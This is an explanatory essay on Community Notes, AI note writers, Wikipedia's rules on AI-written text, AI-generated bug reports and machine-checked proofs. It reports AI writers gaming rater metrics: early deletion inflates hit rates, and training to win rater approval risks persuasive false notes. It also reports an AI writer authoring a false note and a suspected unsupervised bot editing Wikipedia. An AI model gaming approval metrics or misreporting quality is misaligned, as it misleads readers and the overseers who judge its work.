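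Ordinary partisanship can have the same effect without any organiser. Once a note appears in public, many more people see it, and some rate it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examined notes that had appeared and later vanished. It reran X's published algorithm without the later ratings from two groups of raters whose judgements had polarised, and the notes' scores rose substantially. Polarised ratings therefore helped to remove these notes, though the raters may have been sincere and some of the notes may have deserved to go. Chuai and colleagues found in 2024 that most notes stayed up once they had appeared.

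Partisanship also influences which posts people try to correct. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* cites research finding that politically motivated users were more likely to flag posts, and that users flagged Republicans' posts as misleading more often than Democrats'. The second finding could reflect bias among note writers, a real difference in how often the posts mislead, or both. The bridging algorithm can hold back unfair notes about Republicans, but misleading posts by Democrats still go uncorrected if nobody writes notes on them.

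People can also bypass the raters. After the "No Kings" protests of October 2025, someone proposed a note claiming that an MSNBC video of a large crowd in Boston was really from 2017. The claim was false, and X's system never approved the note. But contributors could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread with some of the authority of Community Notes attached. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them, which he later deleted.

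### Meta's and TikTok's versions

Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025 and replaced it with notes. Its system uses X's open-source algorithm, according to de la Fuente and colleagues. TikTok launched a similar feature, Footnotes, in July 2025. The available figures measure somewhat different things on each platform.

| | X | Meta | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it operates | Worldwide | United States, with a test in 16 Latin American countries | United States |
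| Contributors | 1.4 million had written or rated a note by June 2026 | Over 70,000 active in September 2025 | 80,000 had qualified at launch |
| Share of notes shown | 9.4% since 2024 | 6% by September 2025 | Not published |
| Public data | Notes, ratings and algorithm | Recent helpful notes only | None |

Meta's programme has grown quickly. By September 2025 it had published only about 900 notes, 6% of the 15,000 proposed. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, collected 6,519 helpful notes from the month before the midterms alone. Meta told him that it publishes an average of about 240 a day. X published roughly 200 a day worldwide between January 2024 and June 2026, based on figures from Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues.

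Mantzarlis had a language model sort the notes by subject, and agreed with its choice for 90% of those he checked. About a quarter of the notes were about American politics. Some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta's professional fact-checkers had not been allowed to flag. Many notes offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact, so a count of helpful notes overstates how many false claims Meta's users corrected.

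Meta also gives notes less force than it gave its fact-checkers' verdicts. Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025) explain in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* that Meta used to stop its algorithms from promoting posts that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading, but did not do this to posts with notes. Readers may decide not to share a post with a note, but Meta may keep recommending it to new people.

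Outsiders can't easily tell whether Meta's notes have the same delays, or whether organised groups are voting them down. Studies of X rely on its public ratings, which let researchers rerun the algorithm and see what changes. Meta has promised its Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, data "on par" with X's. By November 2026 it was still publishing only a page of links to recent notes, and Mantzarlis had to build his collection from the data feed behind that page. The Board has said that notes are not an adequate replacement for fact-checking, but Meta began its Latin American test in September as a step towards replacing fact-checking there too.

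### Whether enough contributors stay

X has had enough note writers so far, mainly because it has kept recruiting new ones. About 40,000 people a month write at least one note, a number that has been stable since the second half of 2024. Including raters, about 605,000 people take part each month. But new writers leave sooner than they used to. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. X can no longer make up for these losses by opening the programme to new countries, because it already operates worldwide.

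Few notes are ever published, and Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested whether disappointment drives authors away. They used a regression discontinuity design, comparing first-time authors whose notes scored just above the 0.40 threshold for publication with those whose notes scored just below it. These notes should be about equally good, so any difference in how many authors return should come from publication itself. About 72% of the 134,525 first-time authors in the sample wrote another note, but the researchers could not establish that publication made them more likely to do so.

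This is a better test than the Wikipedia studies that linked rejected edits to newcomers leaving, because it compares people whose work was of nearly the same quality. However, the researchers used each note's final score, so an author counted as a near miss may have seen her note displayed for a day before it lost its status. An unpublished note may also discourage people less than a reverted edit, since most notes stay unpublished and nobody has to tell the author that hers was bad.

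The programme depends heavily on its most active members. Since 2024, 1% of authors have written 36% of all helpful notes, so losing a few hundred of these authors could reduce the supply of helpful notes more than losing thousands of occasional writers. AI note writers could do some of that work, but they can't replace the raters, whose monthly activity had been roughly flat for two years, according to de la Fuente and colleagues.

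## AI note writers under human raters

X admitted the first AI note writer to Community Notes in September 2025. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) reports that AI accounts were writing about an eighth of all proposed notes by March 2026. The news site Indicator found that eight of these accounts wrote 50.3% of publicly visible notes in the first three weeks of May. People still do all the rating, and they have little more time for it than before.

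Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* how the programme tries to stop notes that are easy to produce from using up that time. They are engineers at SpaceXAI, which runs the programme, and most of their figures cover four weeks in June 2026.

### How a writer earns its quota

AI writers use the AI Note Writer API, a public interface that lets programs fetch posts, submit notes and track what happens to them. Anyone can register a writer, but raters don't see its notes until its 50 most recent notes pass an automatic trial. At least 95% of those notes must contain working links, and at least 98% must pass a detector for abusive language. A small language model called ClaimOpinion then scores each note by predicting whether people will think it addresses the post's claims without offering opinions. At least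 30% of the notes must score above the 20th percentile of past helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

The trial doesn't seem very hard. Of the 65 accounts that began it, 13 never submitted 50 notes, and 47 of the other 52 passed. Because only the latest 50 notes count, a weak writer can presumably keep trying.

X sorts the posts it offers to AI writers into four feeds. The smallest contains about 430 posts a day, each of which several users have asked someone to check. The largest contains about 24,400, including posts where somebody merely asked X's chatbot, Grok, whether the claim was true. It is much faster, with a median post age of about three hours instead of ten, but a smaller share of its posts will ever receive a helpful note. To see more than the smallest feed, a writer needs at least 100 notes and a good record with raters, which X measures by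 its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all counted notes

An unhelpful note is one that raters have rejected. A note that is still undecided counts only after it has received ten ratings, so writers aren't penalized for writing notes on obscure posts. X normally calculates the rate over the last 14 days, or over the last 100 notes if that gives a higher rate.

Suppose two AI writers each have 200 counted notes. The first has 30 rated helpful and 10 rated unhelpful, so its hit rate is (30 − 10)/200, or 10%, and it may submit 50 notes a day. The second has 50 helpful and 10 unhelpful, so its hit rate is 20% and it may submit 500 a day, the maximum. Having 20 more helpful notes therefore multiplies the quota by ten. If both writers submit their full quotas and the same share of their notes is rated helpful, the first will add about 7.5 helpful notes a day and the second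 125.

This protects reviewing capacity by giving most of the raters' attention to writers whose notes they have approved before. The standard is high compared with how human writers usually perform. Of the human-written notes that have a verdict or at least ten ratings, 10.4% were judged helpful and 9.0% unhelpful. An AI writer with the same record would have a hit rate of 1.4% and could submit only five notes a day.

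A writer's limit drops to five notes a day if raters reject three of its last five notes that received a verdict, and to two a day if they reject eight of the last ten. A writer also can't submit more than five times its recent daily average, which stops anyone from building a good record on a few easy notes and then submitting hundreds. But the quota applies to each writer separately, so the total number of notes can still grow if more writers join.

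### X's own writer

The largest user of the interface is X itself. Its Community Writer, which runs on several accounts, first predicts which posts are likely to receive a helpful note. Two versions of Grok research those posts and draft notes, and other AI models discard drafts they predict raters will reject. In the four weeks studied, the Community Writer drafted about 240,000 notes and submitted about 40,000. About 3,600 of these, or one in 66 drafts, were rated helpful and shown under a post.

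After submission, the Community Writer checks the ratings every minute. It can delete a note after three or four ratings if it predicts with very high confidence that the note will fail, or after five if its confidence is somewhat lower. X doesn't require other AI writers to do this, but they can delete their own notes too, and the most successful can follow their ratings live. Purnell found that AI notes received 55 ratings on average, and estimated that each rating took 1.5 minutes. Deleting a weak note after five ratings instead of 55 would save volunteers 75 minutes.

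Early deletion also improves a writer's record. A writer with 40 helpful and 10 unhelpful notes out of 200 has a hit rate of 15% and may submit 200 notes a day. If it deletes the 10 bad notes before raters finish rejecting them, they still count in the total but not as unhelpful, so the hit rate rises to 20% and the quota to 500. This may be a fair reward for withdrawing mistakes quickly, but it makes a low rejection rate weaker evidence of quality. Miller and colleagues sensibly count deleted notes as failures when they compare writers' quality.

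In June the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of helpful ones, while using 22% of ratings. It thus produced about 3.8 times as many helpful notes per rating as all other writers combined. Purnell had found a similar gap for AI writers in general, which needed 304 ratings per helpful note, compared with 908 for people. The Community Writer's advantage comes partly from early deletion and probably also from avoiding divisive posts, where notes can collect many ratings without ever passing.

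Miller and colleagues say that AI notes add to what people write. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI notes, 30% had only human ones, and the rest had both. They infer that people saw the AI notes on that 42% and felt no need to propose another. The number of helpful notes per day rose by 86% between September 2025, just before the first AI writer started, and September 2026.

That is a large gain, but AI notes seem to have replaced some human work. X's six accounts wrote 55% of all helpful notes in September 2026, according to *Briefing* (DiResta, 2026), a newsletter item written with Indicator's editors. For every 100 helpful notes a day before AI writers, there were then 186. About 102 of those came from X and 84 from everyone else, including other bots. People were therefore writing at least 16% fewer helpful notes than a year earlier, although the two sources cover slightly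 different weeks.

People may have stopped bothering with posts that a bot had already covered, but the decline may also have had other causes. Purnell found that the number of human notes, helpful or not, held fairly steady until March. Research described by Indicator found that the numbers of requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch. But Grok is a chatbot that answers users directly, so this isn't evidence about the effect of AI note writers.

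### Are AI notes better than people's?

Two independent evaluations seem to disagree. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built their own AI writer and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. They used Grok to search for evidence and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and, if so, to write it. They then used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same set of posts. Purnell, at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, used seven months of public data on all 24 active AI writers and every human writer.

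| | Li and Bakker: AI | Li and Bakker: people | Purnell: AI | Purnell: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 1,614 | 1,332 | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Helpful | 13.1% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Unhelpful | 1.1% | 4.1% | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Helpful, among notes with a verdict | 92% | 81% | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Average ratings per note | 59.5 | 109.9 | 54.8 | 81.3 |

(The 92% and 81% are calculated from the rows above them.)

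The human success rate was twice as high in Li and Bakker's sample as across the whole platform. X offers AI writers posts that users have already flagged, and a note on such a post is more likely to succeed whoever writes it. Purnell's human success rate also covers every other kind of post. It includes notes saying that a post is not misleading, which AI writers can't submit and which make up about 18% of human notes. Much of the AI writers' two-to-one lead in Purnell's study could therefore come from the choice of posts.

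Li and Bakker's AI writer had a lower raw helpful rate than people, at least partly because it started late. X doesn't release a post to AI writers until enough users have flagged it, while a person can write a note at once. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median AI note received 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human note. The scoring formula described earlier marks down notes with few ratings, so this difference alone can decide whether a note appears. A note whose ratings average 0.55, after allowing for leniency and viewpoint, would score 0.39 and stay hidden with 22 ratings, but would score 0.47 and appear with 51.

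Li and Bakker compared individual ratings. Neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher than human ones on a 100-point scale. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 1 point higher, which matters because a note needs approval from both sides. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the pairs received equal ratings, and the AI note was rated higher in 54.4% of the rest. The AI writer therefore had a real but modest advantage. Raters could see which notes came from AI, so the study can't separate their opinion of a note from their opinion of AI.

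Purnell's most favourable measure covers only notes that have reached a verdict, of which raters found 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human notes helpful. This avoids penalising notes that nobody has had time to rate, but it leaves out most notes. Purnell uses the measure to predict that if raters got through 7,040 neglected AI notes, 6,193 would be rated helpful. This assumes that neglected notes are as good as those with a verdict. Only a third of the waiting notes that Laprevotte examined had high enough average ratings. Most of those notes presumably came from people, so the comparison isn't exact, but 6,193 looks optimistic.

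The study's estimate of savings is weaker still. It values the AI writers' work at $577,000 to $3.4 million, but this counts all 31,464 notes, including the 82% that hadn't reached helpful status. At its middle assumption of one hour of professional work per note, the 5,673 helpful notes were worth about $313,000, less than half of the $646,500 that Purnell estimates for the raters' time.

A third evaluation, Gong and Wu's *Characterizing AI Fact-Checkers and Their Contributions on Community Notes* (2026), found that expert contributors did better than AI writers. This is compatible with the other results because the average human writer sets a low standard. Only 3.5% of people who wrote notes in June met X's criteria for a "top writer", which include having at least ten more helpful notes than unhelpful ones. DiResta likewise reports that some of the most prolific human writers do better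 than X's accounts, about 9% of whose notes (counting deleted ones) become helpful. Very few people write as many notes as the bots, however. In Purnell's data, just one human account wrote more than 1,000 in seven months.

AI writers are also worse than people at recognizing when a post doesn't need a note. In Purnell's data, 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings on AI notes cited "note not needed", compared with 42.4% for human notes. One bot correctly identified the origin of a character in a meme but missed that the post was a joke. Li and Bakker found the same weakness even though their AI writer had a separate step for rejecting such posts, which screened out 29% of the posts it received. Over the seven months in Purnell's data, raters marked AI notes "not needed" about 277,000 times, which took roughly 6,900 hours of volunteers' time.

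### What the raters control

According to Miller and colleagues, a founding principle is that users, not the platform or an AI, decide which notes appear. This is still literally true, because every AI note needs the raters' approval. Raters do stop bad notes, such as the false one about the "No Kings" protest video that, according to Columbia Journalism Review, an AI writer had produced.

But ratings measure approval, and the AI writers' success depends on predicting it. None of the trial's three checks tests whether a note is true, since a link can work without supporting the note. The Community Writer has a stricter check for posts with pictures or video. For example, a note that calls an image old must cite a page showing exactly the same image. But the Community Writer's other main filters estimate whether raters will like a note, and X trained one of its two Grok writers on what people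 had found helpful.

Li and colleagues had recommended this kind of training in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* under the name "reinforcement learning from community feedback". In their research agenda, they also asked how to keep it from producing notes that are persuasive but wrong. The evaluations so far can't answer that, because Miller and colleagues, Li and Bakker, and Purnell all judge notes by their ratings, so each would count a convincing false note as a success. Li and Bakker did find that their AI writer cited somewhat more reliable sources than people did, averaging 3.48 against 3.21 on a scale from 0 to 5. This is reassuring, but an AI writer can misread a reliable source. Experts would need to check a sample of AI notes, as medical professionals did with the notes on COVID-19.

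Predicting approval also affects which notes raters see. Suppose a writer's ordinary notes have a hit rate of 20%, enough for the full quota of 500 notes a day, but its accurate notes about elections have a hit rate of only 4% because raters split along party lines. If a quarter of its notes concern elections, its overall hit rate falls to 16% and its quota to 260. An operator who wants to publish as many notes as possible therefore does better by avoiding elections.

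There is some evidence against this worry. Purnell found that 15.8% of AI notes on politics were rated helpful, compared with 5.7% of human ones, so AI note writers are still covering the subject. Neutral wording may help their notes appeal to raters on both sides. They may also be choosing less divisive political posts.

The Community Writer makes such choices on a large scale. In June it drafted notes on 76,787 posts from the largest feed but submitted notes on only 8,981 of them. Many of the discarded drafts were surely poor or unnecessary. Others may have been accurate notes that the software predicted raters would disagree about. Under the older arrangement, raters would have seen those notes and might have agreed on some of them. Miller and colleagues don't report how many of the discarded drafts were accurate, although experts could find out by checking a random sample.

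### A bot for election rumours

DiResta tried to use the system for the posts that an operator concerned about its quota would avoid. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes an AI note writer that looks for requests about American elections. Several AI models sort the requests, draft notes and check one another's work, and DiResta approves each note before submitting it.

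Finding the facts was harder than she had expected. A bot can look up when polling places close, but to explain a video of a ballot worker doing something odd, it needs an account from somebody who knows what happened. Many state and local government websites block bots. Officials may reply to a rumour on Facebook or X, where a person can read the reply but her bot often can't, though she can pay for access to X. The bot must then wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information. AI can write a note in seconds, but how soon it can address a new rumour still depends on how quickly people investigate.

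The other difficulty was getting accurate notes past the raters. According to DiResta's earlier article, people and AI writers submitted roughly fifty notes to correct the rumour about Spencer Pratt's votes, but none appeared. She also discusses a note her own bot wrote about a false rumour that the politician James Talarico had been hospitalised in a mental institution. She concludes that accurate, neutral wording doesn't guarantee publication. More AI writers would therefore do little about election claims of this kind, most of which carried no note before the midterms.

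These failures show that no writer, including X's, can publish a note without raters' approval. But raters have only this veto, and the writers and their operators decide which posts to address and what to say about them.

### When the platform writes the notes

For about a year, outsiders didn't know who ran the largest bots. In May Indicator wrote that power over the notes was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". In June Purnell described the most productive AI writers as small operators, often individuals, and argued against state AI rules that such people could not afford to follow. Miller and colleagues then released their paper and code, which showed that X had produced most of the AI notes. DiResta calculated that X's six accounts wrote more than 90% of the AI notes in September.

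DiResta points out that Community Notes was supposed to take decisions about misinformation away from the platform, and that X has now regained much of this power. X has considerable influence over which posts get corrected, but it hasn't captured the system, because raters can still reject everything it writes. If X told its AI note writer to skip posts by the company's owner, raters would see fewer notes on those posts, though other people and bots could still write some. There is no evidence that X has done this, and researchers could look for missing notes because the notes are public.

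Miller and colleagues reply that the Community Writer has no special privileges. It uses the same public interface as everyone else, faces the same trial and quotas, and runs separately from the company's internal systems. Users' requests and questions determine which posts enter the feeds. X has also published the Community Writer's code and prompts, so anyone can inspect or copy them.

DiResta responds that equal rules don't remove X's advantages in cost and access. Notes often need to cite other posts on X, which the company can search for free but outsiders must pay to access. Few unpaid volunteers could afford 240,000 drafts a month. A writer with a good record can also use the largest and fastest feed, so its notes come first and receive more ratings, which further helps its record. When the Community Writer and another writer both proposed notes on a post, and neither deleted its note,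 the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. Against other AI writers, it was first 95% of the time.

Outside bots may not add much diversity either. Mahadevan says in *How this bot compares to other AI Community Notes writers* that most of the leading bots are built on Grok, whose search tool can read the full thread under a post in a way no other model can. If Grok misunderstands a subject, several supposedly separate writers may repeat the mistake. The raters are then the main safeguard, but they may find a well-sourced error especially convincing when two or three notes agree on it.

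Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, also told Indicator that people clearly value AI notes, since so many of them now appear. That is good evidence of approval, but it doesn't establish accuracy, and it leaves out notes that raters never saw. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they compared their writer only with all other AI writers combined, without adjusting for costs or for the feeds each one used. They say they are working on a fairer way to compare writers directly.

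X is also testing "collaborative notes", in which an AI model writes a draft and contributors rate it and suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) studies this format. A contributor who knows that a source is out of date can help correct the note instead of just voting against it. Suggesting changes takes longer than rating, so it would be hard to do for every AI draft.

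## When AI submissions outgrow the people who check them

X sets quotas for AI note writers because a program can draft a note much faster than people can rate it. Wikipedia's editors and the maintainers of free software face the same imbalance. Whether they can cope depends on how much human time it takes to find one submission worth keeping:

checking time per good submission = time to check one ÷ share that are good

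Suppose a language model takes a minute to write an article on Latchkey with 20 citations. An editor who needs ten minutes to compare each source with the text will spend three hours and 20 minutes checking it. If one in three such articles is sound, editors will spend ten hours checking for every article worth keeping, which is probably enough time to write one. The real figure would be lower because an editor can reject a bad article after a few failed citations, but a sound one still needs the full check.

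### Why Wikipedia accepted ClueBot NG

Wikipedia has allowed bots since 2002, as long as people approve and supervise them. ClueBot NG, which began undoing vandalism on the English edition in 2010, saves editors time because it removes bad submissions without adding text for them to check.

Earlier bots looked for forbidden words and other simple signs, and caught only 5% to 10% of vandalism. ClueBot NG instead learns from edits that volunteers have labelled as vandalism or constructive, according to its operators in Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*. It estimates how likely an edit is to be vandalism from the individual words added, and makes a separate estimate from two-word phrases. Words common in good edits lower the estimate. A neural network then combines these estimates with other statistics about the edit into a score between 0 and 1.

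The operators decide what share of good edits they are willing to lose, and the software finds the cut-off score that catches the most vandalism within that limit, using labelled edits that it did not train on. The limit was 0.25% when one of the developers wrote in *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010) that people generally accepted this loss in exchange for removing more than half of all vandalism. The operators later reduced it to 0.1%.

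The table applies both limits to 100,000 edits, assuming that 7,000 are vandalism.

| Limit on good edits lost | Vandalism caught | Vandalism left to people | Good edits undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 3,850 (55%) | 3,150 | 233 |
| 0.1% | 2,800 (40%) | 4,200 | 93 |

The stricter limit spares 140 good edits but leaves people with a third more vandalism. That may still be worthwhile, because the bot's mistakes fall mostly on newcomers, whom a revert may drive away. The bot skips whitelisted users and people with many edits and few warnings. Someone it has wrongly reverted can redo the edit, and the bot normally won't revert that person again on the same page for the rest of the day.

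ClueBot NG broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used these outages as natural experiments. While the bot was down, the typical time to revert a bad edit almost doubled and a smaller share of edits was undone, but people and other tools eventually caught up with the rest. The bot's main contribution was therefore speed, which matters because readers see edits at once. Four short outages don't show what would happen if the bot disappeared for good. Volunteers may be able to clear a backlog of a few weeks but not one that keeps growing.

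### Tools that leave the decision to editors

A bot can undo an obscenity on its own, but a factual error usually needs a person's judgement. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLAIRE, a tool that searches Wikipedia for statements that contradict one another and shows an editor the evidence. If one article dates Latchkey's release to 2016 and another to 2018, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction alone doesn't reveal which. The paper estimates that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there.

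In a small test, experienced editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies in the same amount of time when they used CLAIRE. But given one consistent and one inconsistent statement, the best fully automatic system would rank them correctly only about 75% of the time. A tool with that accuracy can help editors decide where to look, but it would do a lot of damage if it could change articles itself.

Citations are a similar case. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes an AI tool, built by a volunteer, that looks for sources that don't support the text citing them. The tool still makes mistakes, so volunteers open the sources themselves, but it could save them many hours if it sends them to the worst citations first. A wrong alert wastes a few minutes of an editor's time, which is less harmful than a wrong AI-written sentence that can mislead readers until somebody happens to check it.

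### Rules against AI-written articles

Researchers at Princeton University estimated that AI had helped write about 5% of 3,000 new English Wikipedia articles from August 2024. Some of these were on harmless subjects, while others promoted businesses or political causes. One Wikipedia reviewer complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts".

Invented sources are the best-known problem with AI-written articles, but they are fairly easy to catch, because an editor can look up a title or an ISBN and find nothing. Real sources that don't support the text take much longer to catch. 林 describes an AI-written passage about the beetle *Estola albosignata* that cited real papers in German and French. They had little to do with the text, and the French one was about a different organism. Somebody had to find both papers and read enough German and French to discover this.

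In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, Wiki Education, an American charity that trains new editors, reports that only 7% of its participants' articles that an AI detector had flagged cited made-up sources. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning that a cited source didn't support the claim attached to it. Many of these articles were written with older models, and the newest models probably do better. Human editors also misread their sources, so it's unclear from this figure how much worse the AI articles were.

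English Wikipedia's editors tightened the rules in three steps. In August 2025, they let administrators immediately delete a page that was obviously machine-generated and that nobody had reviewed. Typical signs are a leftover phrase such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on" and references that make no sense. Deleting an article normally takes a seven-day discussion, as heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* explains. A supporter quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* argued that generating bogus content quickly is a problem if editors can't delete it just as quickly.

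In November 2025 Wikipedia's editors adopted a short guideline, quoted by Willison (2025), against using language models to write new articles "from scratch". It did not cover additions to existing articles. On 20 March 2026 they replaced it with a broader one, *Writing articles with large language models*, which prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided they review the changes and the model adds no content. They may also use a model to translate articles from other editions of Wikipedia, under separate rules that require them to know the language well enough to check the result.

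404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* gives the vote as 40 to 2, and other outlets repeated this. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, mentions only a discussion among more than 40 editors, which is consistent with that count. A few dozen people therefore decided for a site with tens of thousands of active editors. Wikipedia's editors don't settle such discussions just by counting votes, but with turnout this low, the 40 to 2 result is weak evidence of what the whole community thinks.

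The German edition's vote was much larger and closer. In February 2026, 208 editors supported a ban and 108 opposed it, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026). Opponents had argued that such an important decision needed a two-thirds majority. Support was 65.8%, and would have met that standard if three opponents had switched sides. The German rule is stricter in some respects, since it covers discussion pages as well as articles, and repeat offenders face a permanent block (The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*). It still allows carefully checked machine translation, spelling and grammar correction, and AI help with research, as long as editors write the text themselves.

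### The case for a ban and the case against

Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of the volunteer group WikiProject AI Cleanup, proposed the English guideline. Lebleu told 404 Media that complaints about language models were taking up more and more of administrators' time, and that editors "were being overwhelmed". Software that edits without supervision was another concern. In early March, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and changed others. Lebleu pointed out to Adair that an AI agent can run 24 hours a day and do more damage than any human editor could, even one using a language model.

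Other supporters worry that invented facts could spread beyond Wikipedia. AI companies train their models on its articles, so an invented fact could come back in a chatbot's answer. Alex Lum, an administrator interviewed by Information Age, called this a feedback loop. Some German supporters had the more positive reason that "By humans, for humans" could become a mark of quality.

The German opponents' best argument, reported in heise online's *German-language Wikipedia considers comprehensive AI ban*, was that editors should judge the result and ignore how somebody produced it. A reader of an accurate article on Latchkey has no reason to care whether a person typed it, but the editor checking it doesn't yet know that it is accurate. If AI-written articles fail more often, knowing that a model wrote one helps the editor, and finding that out takes much less work than reading 20 sources.

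This defence of the ban becomes weaker as models improve. Jimmy Wales said in June 2026 that newer models invent fewer facts but that the problem was still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). Suppose only one AI-written article in 50 contained a serious error. Editors would still have to check all 50 to find it, so the work per article would hardly change. But they could reasonably start to check a sample and trust the rest, as they already do with experienced contributors. A permanent ban would rule this out for AI-written text even if it became more reliable than most people's writing.

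Small editions have the most to gain from AI writing and the least protection against it. Greenlandic Wikipedia filled up with faulty AI translations until its administrator, Kenneth Wehr, who was not a native speaker, asked the wider community to consider its future. The edition has since shut down. But Wikimedia Deutschland reports that an AI writing and translation tool is popular on Korean Wikipedia. An editor of Wikipedia in Kannada, a language of southern India, calls AI a "game changer", though he stresses that people must check every article. Korean and Kannada have tens of millions of speakers, while Greenlandic has well under 100,000, which may explain some of the difference.

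### Enforcing the ban

No detector can prove that a model wrote a text. Under English Wikipedia's guideline, style alone doesn't justify punishing an editor, because some people naturally write like a language model. A high detector score isn't enough for quick deletion. Lum told Information Age that volunteers often cite em dashes as evidence, although Wikipedia's own style calls for them.

Editors therefore treat doubtful style as a reason to investigate. They compare the text with its sources, look up who added it, and check that person's other recent edits. In difficult cases they can ask for help on a public noticeboard. Filters also automatically flag edits that look AI-generated, and since September 2026 the English edition's editing software has shown a warning when someone pastes text containing hidden data from a major chatbot.

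A careful person can evade the ban by removing the hidden data and rewriting a few sentences, but if she has also checked every source, this does Wikipedia little harm. Careless people are easier to catch, and they create most of the work for reviewers. The rules probably help most by letting reviewers stop early. Under the verifiability policy, an editor who wants to remove a statement with a plausible source is expected to name a specific problem. That is reasonable when a person has taken the trouble to find the source, but much less so when a program can produce 20 plausible citations in a minute. With quick deletion, an administrator who finds three nonsensical references can delete the submission without checking the other 17.

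David Lovett, a veteran editor, told Adair that the guideline isn't strict enough. But a total ban would be even harder to enforce, because someone who asks a chatbot to fix her grammar leaves almost no trace.

### Bug reports and the people who fix bugs

Software projects have long paid strangers to report security flaws. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, began doing so in 2019. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of that year's reports looked like careless AI output, and that only about 5% of all reports had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours.

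If three people spend an hour each on a report and 5% of reports are genuine, the team spends 60 hours for every real vulnerability. At 15%, which is closer to curl's rate in earlier years, it would spend 20. Stenberg ended the payments in January 2026 to remove the incentive for badly researched reports. Someone who can generate a report for nothing will find even a 1% chance of a $500 reward attractive. Polymarket's bond discourages such gambles by making careless proposers pay, but a fee for reporting flaws would also put off honest people who can't afford it.

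AI can't be the whole explanation. If about 20% of the reports looked AI-generated and 95% were wrong, most of the wrong ones did not obviously come from AI. Some probably did without looking like it, but rewards also attract people who don't understand the program. Some AI-assisted reports are also useful. In autumn 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of problems he found with AI tools, which led to about 50 fixes. Rogers is an expert who chose the tools and looked through their results before sending them, so curl's maintainers received a much higher share of useful reports.

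Other projects are trying to require that kind of care. *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, a proposal for a widely used set of programming tools, allows AI assistance but treats a contribution as "extractive" if it is worth less than the time the project spends reviewing it. Reviewers may use AI too, but must not let it decide whether to accept a contribution. The Linux man-pages project, which writes reference manuals, forbids any content made with the help of AI, according to the policy Alex (2025) posted to a mailing list. That rule is simpler, but it would turn away work like Rogers's.

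Good reports create a different bottleneck. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that its AI models have found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed. Maintainers had not necessarily rejected or ignored the rest, since some reports may have been recent and a project can fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger.

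Many of the 4,866 flaws may well be real, in which case better filtering would not get rid of the work. A maintainer has to understand the flaw, change the code without breaking anything else, test the change and release a new version. At three hours per flaw, the backlog would take about 14,600 hours, or eight years of full-time work for one person. The work is spread over many projects, but some of them depend on one or two volunteers. AI can also write repairs, but a maintainer must check them, and a bad repair could introduce a new flaw into a program that millions of people use.

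Maintainers could automate some of the checking. If a report includes a small program meant to trigger the flaw, they can run it on an isolated computer and see whether it does. This would dismiss many invented reports with little effort. A person must still decide whether a crash affects security, and some real flaws are hard to demonstrate this way.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can go further, because a computer can check a whole proof. A person or an AI system writes the proof in the language of a proof assistant, such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks whether every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof, even if it looks convincing to a mathematician.

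Volume matters much less here. If an AI system submits 10,000 proofs and only one is correct, the kernel can reject the other 9,999 without anyone reading them. In the formula, the share of good submissions is tiny, but the human time needed to check each one is close to zero. The AI system also doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the kernel's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. If the 10,000 proofs were in ordinary prose, experts would have to read them, and a subtle gap in one could take weeks to find.

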